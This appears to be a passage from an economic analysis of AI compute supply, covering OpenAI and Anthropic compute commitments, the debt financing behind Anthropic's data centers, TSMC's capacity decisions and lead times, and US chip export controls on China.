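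OpenAI's leaders may not have been equally confident in private. According to press reports cited in studioalpha's *The Question Hiding Underneath ChatGPT's Scale*, the company had missed internal targets for users and revenue, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, worried about paying for future compute contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Altman and Friar responded that they agreed on buying as much compute as possible.

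### Two companies in one chip market

Despite Amodei's caution, Anthropic did not buy much less compute than OpenAI relative to its size in 2025. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of $7.3 billion for Anthropic's compute spending that year, and Epoch AI cites media reports of $16 billion for OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
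| Compute spending, 2025 | about $16 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| Future commitments, late 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | about $55 billion |
| Power capacity expected in 2027 | "low double-digit" GW | 7 to 8 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills were each about 80% of the company's annualized revenue at the end of the year. Anthropic had more power capacity per billion dollars of revenue, about 0.16 gigawatts compared with OpenAI's 0.1. The companies differed mainly in their commitments to future purchases, which were about 70 times annualized revenue for OpenAI and about 6 times for Anthropic. These totals are not fully comparable, because Altman's figure for OpenAI may include plans as well as signed contracts, while Anthropic's covers only minimum purchases and leaves out equipment leases.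 Adding the $50 billion infrastructure plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025 raises its ratio only to about 12.

Anthropic then had to buy compute in a hurry. In April 2026, it signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium for xAI's Colossus 1. Anthropic also agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from $55 billion to about $266 billion in the first half of the year. By November, its purchase and lease obligations totaled $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

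Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Anthropic, Amended*. That is about half of its compute bill for the third quarter. Short-term compute usually costs more per unit, but a developer that runs short and can get it loses only the extra cost rather than the whole margin. This makes it more sensible to order cautiously in advance, but the option exists only while someone else has spare machines. Much of Anthropic's extra capacity came from xAI. From early 2027 either side can end those contracts on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could escape the cost if demand fell, but it could also lose the compute when it needed it most.

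OpenAI also ran short of compute, despite its larger commitments. It added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. OpenAI was trying to buy as much compute as possible and still reported shortages, which is modest evidence that suppliers or lenders limited its purchases.

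### What the comparison can identify

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the same few factories, so a worldwide shortage of memory or packaging affects both. If one company's compute grows faster, the cause must be something that differs between them. Comparing them can therefore show that developers' decisions and circumstances affect their shares of the chip supply. The comparison can't show what determines the total supply, because it excludes everything the two companies have in common, including how fast suppliers expand.

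The comparison can also exaggerate the effect of an order. Suppose OpenAI orders 100 more units and receives them. Suppliers make 40 of them because of the order, and the other 60 would otherwise have gone to Anthropic. The difference between the two companies' compute widens by 160 units, although OpenAI gained only 100 and the world's total rose by only 40.

Several other differences make it hard to attribute the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic to managers' judgment. Their difference in revenue alone could explain their different compute bills in 2025. Lenders may also charge them different interest rates. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Amodei thinks business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, are less fickle than consumers, which would make its demand easier to forecast.

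A developer's partners also influence how much compute it buys. Anthropic uses large numbers of chips designed by Google and Amazon, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's, so a shortage of one design would affect them differently. The Decoder describes how Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google fund AI companies on condition that the companies spend the money on the investors' own hardware or cloud services. Under such terms, the supplier partly decides what the developer orders. Contracts signed years earlier also give a developer compute in 2026 for reasons unrelated to that year's chip market.

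An ideal comparison would be between two developers with the same revenue, credit, partners and existing contracts, one of which ordered more only because its managers were more optimistic. Anthropic's shortage in a single year, 2026, does not prove that it ordered too little in 2025. For a developer that fears unused capacity, even the best order will fall short in most years.

### The debt behind Anthropic's buildout

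A small order may also mean that the developer couldn't finance a larger one. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi. It had $70.7 billion in payments due in the 12 months from the end of September, so those funds would cover nearly two years at that rate. But the companies that own Anthropic's compute rely partly on debt, so Anthropic's growth also depends on their lenders.

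In August 2026, Epoch AI traced almost $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo lend the money to AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the purpose. It buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so that the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

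| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, which earns money when Anthropic deploys more TPUs, guarantees the A1 and A2 debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers their remaining loss, reportedly up to $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that money plus $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would get nothing.

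At the B rate, the A2 debt would cost $660 million more in interest a year. Epoch AI treats the difference between the two rates as an upper limit on the guarantee's value to investors, because A2 lenders are also repaid first.

The other $15.2 billion pays for five data center sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. At each site, a separate company borrows the construction money and leases the finished building to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf. Even with Google's backing, the $3.2 billion of debt there carries 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction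 delays.

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the expansion, and much of the financing was arranged before its revenue surged. Epoch AI therefore concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth.

The evidence supports that conclusion better for Anthropic in early 2026 than for developers in general. Few borrowers have a tenant that is growing so fast and has two large suppliers ready to guarantee its payments. Broadcom guarantees 87% of the TPU debt, so most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's. Only the $4.5 billion of B debt shows whether investors would lend against just Anthropic's promise to pay and the equipment.

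Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028. If each gigawatt needed the same $30 billion guarantee, the total would approach $600 billion, although earlier guarantees would shrink as Anthropic and other tenants paid rent.

The five site loans also share risks because they all rely on Fluidstack's rent and Google's support. In a November working paper, described in Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su model how one company's missed payments affect other borrowers. In their stress scenario, private losses were about 30% lower when they removed these effects between key firms.

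Another weakness is that Epoch AI studied only deals that closed, so its sample would look the same even if lenders had rejected many other projects during the same months.

### Tighter credit since August

By the autumn, some of those rejections had become visible. In Bloomberg's *Wall Street's AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, more than 30 people involved in data center financing all said that raising money had become much harder within months. The investment firm Carlyle had turned down several deals, and a large European bank was close to its lending limit for the sector. Yields on the highest-rated data center bonds had risen from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%, and at least 18 riskier financings yielded 10% or more.

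Even a connection to Anthropic no longer guaranteed cheap loans. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) describes nervous lenders and high interest rates for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. According to Bloomberg, the loan's yield rose above 11%.

Lenders are also unwilling to fund projects that a tenant can easily abandon. One hedge fund rejected a deal because the tenant could leave if construction ran more than three months late. A right to leave reduces how much a developer loses if it orders too much compute, so the developer can afford to order more. But that right also passes the risk to the lender, who may then refuse to fund the building.

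Many deals still closed. In November the data center company Pure DC arranged a financing package of about $1.9 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Oaktree-backed Pure DC lines up USD 1.9 bn financing framework* (2026), although lenders had become more selective. AI-related borrowing reached $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $101 billion a year earlier, according to Morgan Stanley data in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*. Interest rates and borrowing both rose, so demand for loans must have increased.

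Higher interest rates alone would not stop most chip purchases. Repaying a $30,000 loan over five years costs about $7,100 a year at 5.75% interest and $8,100 at 11%, an increase of 15%. H100 rents rose by more than that during 2026. Buildings are more sensitive to rates because their loans last longer and their rents are often fixed in advance. Repaying $1 billion over 15 years costs 21% more each year at 8% than at 5%, and the owner may be unable to pass the increase on to tenants.

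Refusals to lend could do more damage, but they reduce the world's compute only if chips go unsold or unused as a result. If a rental company can't borrow, a richer buyer may buy the chips instead. Nvidia's data center revenue doubled in the year to October, which suggests that chips were still selling. Tighter credit would probably affect Anthropic mainly after 2027. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or come with termination rights, and only about $4.3 billion of that is expected to be spent by the end of September 2027.

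## How chip suppliers decide how much to build

Chip suppliers, like the developers who buy from them, have to predict demand, but they have to do it further ahead. A developer reserves compute a year or two in advance, while a company building a chip plant has to guess what customers will want three to five years later. The capacity that limits compute this year therefore depends on what suppliers expected several years ago, based partly on what buyers had promised.

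### How long each kind of expansion takes

Epoch AI has estimated how long different ways of getting more compute take. The middle column gives the amount one developer must invest in compute before each step becomes the main source of delay, not the cost of the step itself.

| Step | One developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
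| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Re-equip an existing chip plant | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

These lead times are estimates, and some rest on only a few cases. For buying chips, Epoch AI cites analysts' reports and a Meta expansion of 10,000 chips that took six months. For re-equipping a plant, it starts with the 12 to 18 months ASML takes to deliver a machine, then adds time to install it and reach good yields. For a new plant, it estimates about three years of construction, based on TSMC's site in Arizona, and adds time for permits and other preparation.

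In January 2026, C.C. Wei said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new TSMC plant takes two to three years. This fits Epoch AI's estimate if he was counting construction alone. In July, he said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new generation of chipmaking technology, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years.

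Pressure from customers can shorten these times somewhat. TSMC moved the start of production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American clients urged it to hurry, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. It has since settled on the third quarter of 2027, two to five quarters earlier than first planned. The building was already complete in January 2026, so even on the faster schedule, volume production will start at least a year and a half after the building was finished.

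TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said new investment would do little to relieve current shortages. The company then planned to invest $52 to $56 billion in 2026, which he said would add almost nothing to output that year and a little in 2027. The investment was meant to raise output in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC would try to get more wafers from its existing plants, partly by converting 5-nanometer equipment to the newer 3-nanometer process.

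### Why suppliers hold back

Most of a chip plant's costs are fixed. A person quoted in The Business Times' *TSMC mulls multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* said each plant at the possible campus would cost at least $20 billion. Suppose a supplier spreads $20 billion over five years, at $4 billion a year, and a full plant sells $10 billion of wafers a year and spends $2 billion on materials, power and staff. The plant makes $4 billion a year when full, breaks even at half capacity and loses $1.6 billion at 30%.

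Falling demand has hurt chipmakers before. The three large memory makers all lost money on chips in 2023, after phone and PC makers cut their orders. TSMC's spending rose during the pandemic electronics boom, when it announced $100 billion of investment over three years, but then stalled. The figures for 2021 to 2023 below are calculated from multi-year totals that TSMC gave in January.

| Period | TSMC's capital expenditure |
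|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | about $33 billion a year |
| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026, budget in January | $52 to $56 billion |
| 2026, budget since July | $60 to $64 billion |

TSMC's capital spending therefore did not rise in the first two years after ChatGPT. Herald Business' *'No scraps left for rivals'* reports that the Chinese broker GF Securities criticized this delay in July 2026. GF Securities argued that spending accelerated only in 2025, 18 months to two years after the AI boom began, and that this was a sign of customers moving to rivals. Other investors seem to have worried that TSMC was spending too much. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) found that the larger capital budget weighed on sentiment, and TSMC's shares fell 7.3% the day after it reported record earnings.

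Suppliers also doubt that orders will last. Wei told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies about demand. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they could afford what they were asking for.

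By July he said he believed each customer was telling him the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." The remaining problem was that forecasts can add up to more than the market will buy even if nobody exaggerates. If three chip designers each expect to win half of a market for 100 chips, together they will ask for 150.

A shortage also costs the supplier less than it costs everyone else. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $4 a year. If a customer uses it, the supplier makes a net profit of $4, and the chip designer makes another $12 on the finished chip. Under the newsvendor rule, the supplier should build for the 50th percentile of demand, since 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. A single company that owned both businesses would lose $16 for each missing unit, so it would build for the 80th percentile, since 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8. If the median forecast is that demand will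 double, with the same spread as in the developer's example, the supplier should prepare for 2-fold growth and the combined company for about 3-fold.

The designer can close this gap by taking on some of the supplier's risk. If it promises to pay $3 of the $4 lost on each idle unit, the supplier loses only $1, and its capacity target also becomes the 80th percentile, since 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Such a promise can increase capacity even if nobody's forecast has changed.

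Competition also pushes suppliers to build more. TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so most customers who can't get wafers will wait. But some are talking to Samsung and Intel, and TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company had "no intention of leaving food on the table for anyone else."

### TSMC's expansion in 2026

The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget is more than twice what it spent in 2024. When the company raised the budget in July, Wei attributed the increase mainly to rising demand but also to higher equipment prices, so part of the increase will not add capacity.

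By July, TSMC's expected equipment needs had risen 1.9-fold, while the midpoint of its capital budget had risen only 15% since January. The gap probably reflects timing, because the budget counts one year's payments and TSMC will pay for many of these machines later. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC left the 2026 budget unchanged in October but still expected to spend far more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC has also ordered tools at existing prices without bargaining for discounts. Giving up those savings for faster delivery suggests that TSMC expects demand to last.

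If industry estimates are right, TSMC will roughly double its packaging capacity in 2027. The supply of finished chips may not grow as much, because chips also need testing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If the number of chips doubled and each took twice as long to test, the industry would need four times as much testing capacity. Wei said in July that testers were already scarce.

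TSMC also checks whether customers will be able to use the chips. In July, Wei told analysts that the company looked at buildings, locations and server racks to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. ServerNews relays a report by The Register, based on TSMC's October earnings call, that the company was sending specialists to the United States to see whether data centers were being built and would have power. In UDN's Taiwanese account of the call, *台積前進德州 魏哲家證實已派團隊評估設廠*, Wei describes these teams and says that cloud companies were well prepared and demand still exceeded supply.

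These visits are better evidence than the answers Wei got in January, when he asked the cloud companies about power. They told him they had arranged it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, but customers who want more wafers will naturally say their sites are ready. Wei's October summary, as UDN reports it, contains no numbers. It is also more optimistic than a June report, mentioned by ServerNews, that builders had started on only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026.

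Because of these checks, the causal diagram needs an arrow from sites with electricity to supplier investment. If TSMC's teams found buildings without power, TSMC could decide to build less, and a power shortage in 2026 would then reduce the supply of chips in 2029.

In October, Wei told investors that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply," according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. His December 4 remark to customers at a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," is weak evidence of a shortage, because he made it as a joke in front of those customers and the president of the United States. Mint, which reports that he was joking, adds that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, went on stage a few minutes later and asked for more.

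TSMC plans to invest a total of $265 billion in Arizona, made up of an original $65 billion, $100 billion added in March 2025 and $100 billion added in July 2026. The company confirmed the total to AFP, according to The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026). Reports of the ceremony contain conflicting figures. Wei announced "another 100 billion" dollars, Donald Trump put the total at $365 billion, and Mint gives both $165 billion and $265 billion in one article. TSMC told Reuters that Wei had been referring to the July pledge, although a White House official repeated Trump's $365 billion figure (Boursorama's *TSMC affirme n'avoir pas augmenté son investissement dans son usine de l'Arizona* carries the Reuters report).

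Even the correct total is a poor guide to future supply, because the pledge has no dates. Wei said in July that the schedule would depend on the market and on customers' needs, so TSMC can slow down if demand weakens. Each dollar also builds less in Arizona, where construction costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to Herald Business.

### How buyers move supply

Nvidia has taken on a large part of its suppliers' risk by committing to buy components and manufacturing capacity. These commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to agreements to buy memory over several years. Based on its revenue and profit margin, the products Nvidia sold in the October quarter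 cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Commitments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to late January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

About 70% of Nvidia's commitments are due before early 2028, too soon for most plants begun in 2026 to contribute. That portion therefore mainly secures Nvidia's share of capacity that already exists or is under construction. The other $118 billion could support plants that suppliers have yet to build. Because memory prices have risen so much, some of the increase in commitments must reflect higher prices, and the number of chips Nvidia has ordered has probably grown less than the dollar total.

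Buyers can also pay for capacity directly. Colette Kress of Nvidia said the company might prepay suppliers or give them other financial help to expand faster. Customers have reportedly offered to fund production lines and lithography machines for SK Hynix, which would go further because the customer would lose the money if demand for memory collapsed. A memory maker might turn down such offers to avoid depending on one customer or to keep prices high.

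Elon Musk's planned Terafab complex in Texas would go further, with a buyer building a whole chip plant. Musk hopes to start volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity, but Musk wants to run the plant himself, while Wei insists that "the fab has to be run by TSMC," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. A buyer can provide the land, building and money for a plant, but would find it harder to acquire TSMC's experience of running one.

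Suppliers also respond to government incentives, so supply can change for reasons other than demand for AI. TSMC's Texas campus reportedly depends on a US tax credit that expires at the end of 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that TSMC told officials a property tax cut would be a factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion plant in Brazos County.

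### Are supply constraints past demand decisions?

Someone who thinks that developers' choices drive compute growth can accept everything about today's shortages and still say that supply constraints are just past demand decisions. That argument needs five premises:

1. Existing capacity limits how many chips suppliers can make this year.
2. Suppliers chose that capacity several years ago.
3. They based their choice on the orders they expected.
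4. Those expectations depended on what buyers decided at the time.
5. If buyers had committed more money, suppliers would have built more, and the extra capacity would be running now.

Existing capacity limits output, though less strictly for AI chips than for all chips, because TSMC can shift production from other chips to AI chips. Lead times support the claim that suppliers chose this capacity years ago. Plants that opened in 2026, for example, mostly result from spending in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC was investing about $30 billion a year. Expected orders clearly influenced how much suppliers built, along with subsidies, competition and the memory of earlier gluts.

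It is less clear that buyers could have changed those expectations. In early 2024 Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI notes that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Altman didn't have the money to pay for what he wanted, so suppliers had no reason to build for it. Anthropic was far too small to make a credible promise to buy on that scale, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have made large ones. If demand decisions in 2023 caused the shortages of 2026, cloud companies and chip designers made most of those decisions.

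The final premise is about what spending could have achieved, which differs by input. The supply of lithography machines probably responds most slowly to spending, since only ASML makes the ones that leading-edge plants need. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced more capacity for 2028. TSMC would still have to install those machines and reach good yields with them, so they would add few chips before late 2028 or 2029.

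Two TSMC executives seem to have contradicted each other about equipment. In June Wei said the company couldn't get enough of it, and in July Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. Both statements can be true if TSMC had already limited its plans to the machines it expected to get. In that case, a bigger order from Nvidia might have led TSMC to plan a larger expansion than it could complete on time.

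Spending early helps more with clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. A supplier can put up the building before it knows how much demand there will be and install the tools later. This costs much less than equipping a plant that might stand idle, and construction no longer adds to the delay when demand rises. But a buyer who notices a shortage only once it arrives is too late to fund the building in advance.

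Evidence on skilled labor is limited. In January an analyst asked Wei about reports that TSMC was struggling to train enough engineers in Taiwan and the United States. Wei talked about construction times and productivity but did not address the reported shortage. Higher pay can quickly attract engineers from other firms, but training new ones to run a leading-edge plant takes years, and hiring from a rival chipmaker may reduce that rival's output.

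The same reasoning applies further up the supply chain, since ASML also chose its capacity according to the orders it expected. Demand could probably have relaxed most of these limits if it had come early enough for suppliers at every stage to expand, and from buyers they believed. Credible commitments in 2023 would very likely have produced more packaging and memory capacity by 2026. The shortage was therefore a result of earlier choices, but that doesn't mean developers chose slower growth, since hardly anyone was willing to risk that much money on AI at the time.

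### Short-run and long-run supply

A chip supplier can increase sales before new plants open, as TSMC did in 2025. Its revenue rose 36% that year, although The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* reports that its production capacity has grown only by mid-single digits a year since 2024. An analyst on the January call estimated that the average wafer price had risen by about 20%, partly because customers were buying more advanced wafers. If all revenue came from wafer sales, these figures imply that TSMC sold about 13% more wafers. If capacity grew by 5%, most of the remaining increase in wafers came from running plants closer to full, which TSMC can't repeat once they are full.

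TSMC can still change what its plants make. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 55% to 66% of its revenue, while smartphones fell from 32% to 22%. In dollars, computing revenue grew by 43% and smartphone revenue fell by 18%. Some of this shift is temporary because phone sales are seasonal. But the supply of AI chips can grow much faster than TSMC's total capacity.

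Lead times determine how quickly the elasticity of supply rises after a price increase. Suppose the price of AI chips rises by 30% and stays there, and suppliers add capacity as each kind of expansion becomes possible. The output figures below are invented, but their timing follows the lead times above. The last column shows the share of growth in demand, measured in logs, that becomes extra output if the elasticity of demand is 1, with higher prices discouraging the rest.

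| Time since the price rise | Main response | Extra output | Elasticity of supply | Share of demand growth met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Run existing lines harder | 3% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 year | Convert lines from other products | 10% | 0.4 | 27% |
| 2 to 3 years | Re-equip plants | 30% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5 years | Build new plants | 100% | 2.6 | 73% |

Elasticities of 0.5 and 3 may therefore both be right for the same industry over different periods. The long-run figure also assumes that suppliers expect the higher price to last. If they expect it to fall within two years, they will increase output from their existing production lines instead of building new ones.

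TSMC has doubled its capital spending since 2024 because its customers asked for more capacity and it believed them. Its prices have moved far less than memory prices, so price is a poor measure of what it responds to. A more useful measure would be how much capacity TSMC adds for each extra dollar a customer commits, but nobody has published an estimate.

Supply would also respond slowly if demand fell. In the earlier example, a full plant brings in $10 billion a year from wafers and costs $2 billion a year to run. Because the $20 billion is already spent, its owner would lose less by keeping it running than by shutting it down, unless prices fell by more than 80%. A collapse in demand for AI chips would therefore reduce prices and capital budgets well before it reduced the number of chips suppliers can make.

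## Events that changed one side at a time

A natural experiment is an event that changes one cause for reasons unrelated to the others. When the United States bars the sale of chips to China, it cuts the supply to Chinese developers without reducing their demand. When a developer stops training a model because the model seems dangerous, its use of compute changes while its hardware stays in place. Both kinds of event happened between 2022 and 2026, as did a large transfer of compute between two rivals and a pause on grid approvals in Texas, though none of these events was a clean experiment.

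### Difference-in-differences

Comparing Chinese developers' compute before and after a rule would reveal little, because compute grows quickly everywhere. Economists therefore subtract the change in a second group that the event did not affect:

estimate = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

Difference-in-differences compares the change in the affected group's compute from before an event to after it with the change in a comparison group's compute over the same period. For quantities that multiply each year, it works better with logarithms. If Chinese developers' compute grew 1.5-fold after a rule and American developers' grew threefold, the estimate is ln 1.5 − ln 3 = −0.69. Chinese developers would then have half the compute they would have had without the rule.

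That conclusion depends on three assumptions. Under parallel trends, both groups would have grown at the same rate without the event. Under no anticipation, the affected group did not change its behavior in advance. Under no spillover, the event did not change the comparison group. When these fail, the method measures

estimate = E − S − A + G,

where E is the true effect on the affected group, S the effect on the comparison group, A the amount by which anticipation had already changed the affected group's starting value, and G the difference in growth that the two groups would have had anyway.

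Chip controls are especially prone to spillover. Suppose two groups of buyers each bought 100 chips last year and would each buy 200 this year without a ban. A ban cuts one group to 80, and suppliers sell the other 120 chips to the second group, which ends up buying 320.

| Chips bought | Last year | This year without the ban | This year with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted buyers | 100 | 200 | 80 |
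| Other buyers | 100 | 200 | 320 |
| Total | 200 | 400 | 400 |

The estimate is (80 − 100) − (320 − 100), or −240, but the restricted buyers lost only 120 chips and the world lost none. Stockpiling adds another error. If the restricted buyers had moved 30 of their 80 purchases into the previous year, the estimate would be −300, even though they would end up with the same number of chips.

### The memory controls of December 2024

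The American restrictions on selling HBM to China produced both errors. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before the new controls closed the market. Those shipments were almost a fifth of the world's HBM sales for the quarter. Chinese buyers were presumably stocking up. At eight stacks per chip, 7 million stacks would be enough for almost 900,000 chips.

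The controls therefore cut Chinese memory imports well before they could cut Chinese chip production. An analyst who looked at production in early 2025 would have found little effect, and one who compared that quarter's imports with the previous quarter's would have overestimated it. The stockpile also helps explain why world HBM sales fell from about $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion between those quarters. Without Samsung's December shipments to China, sales would have risen slightly, from about $6.1 billion to $6.5 billion.

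The spillover was also large. The four American chip designers' share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 90% in 2025. That increase was worth about $4 billion at 2024's market size and $8 billion at 2025's. They would have gained some of this anyway, because they were moving to chips that need more memory and could have outbid Chinese customers.

The controls helped American designers, which makes them a poor comparison group for Chinese designers. The episode shows that limiting one country's purchases can raise another country's chip production when memory is scarce, but not that the world had less compute as a result, at least in 2025.

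### How much compute Chinese developers have

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the well-known Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, a model from late 2025, attributes gaps in the model's general knowledge to its having been trained with less compute than the leading closed models.

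Liang's statement describes a developer limited by its chip supply rather than its budget. He was funding DeepSeek from his own hedge fund, so he had no outside investors to make excuses to. The technical report is less direct evidence, because a developer can use less compute by choice. The controls also don't prevent large models altogether. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). How much compute Moonshot used, and in which country, cannot be determined from the number of parameters.

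No reliable total exists for Chinese developers' compute. The customs-based estimate that China received about 10% of the compute added since 2022 measures where the chips went, not who uses them, and it can easily miss smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. At the top of that range, the number of smuggled chips would be comparable to Nvidia's legal sales of its H20 chip in one quarter.

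Controls also encourage domestic production, which reduces their effect over time. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms worked harder on their own accelerators after 2022, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C became usable for training and inference, though slower than Nvidia's chips. If a ban removes 100 imported chips and leads to 30 equivalent domestic ones, the net loss is 70 chips. The memory controls hinder this response because domestic AI chips need HBM too.

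Even with perfect data, it is doubtful that Chinese developers' compute would have grown in parallel with OpenAI's and Anthropic's without the export controls. Those two companies' compute grew along with their revenue, and Chinese developers might have bought less than them even in an open market. The controls very probably reduced Chinese developers' compute, but the available figures aren't enough to estimate by how much.

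### When two governments controlled the same chips

Relaxing an export limit can be as informative as imposing one. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States, exports could not reduce the production capacity available to Americans, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff. Because the Chinese limit rose with American purchases, American buyers could not serve as an independent comparison group.

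By May 11, the Commerce Department had approved the export to China of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips across 21 applications, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The requests were roughly twice the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. They may overstate Chinese demand, because companies can order more than they need when supply is rationed.

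Approval did not lead to deliveries at first. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reported that the United States had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, with a limit of 75,000 chips for most of them, but that Nvidia had delivered none. The firms had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly feared that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities.

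As the United States loosened its limit, China imposed its own. In the minimum model described earlier, licenses for 880,000 chips don't increase deliveries if Beijing allows only a few thousand in. The episode can't show how many H200s Chinese developers would have bought if free to choose, and it isn't evidence that they had enough compute.

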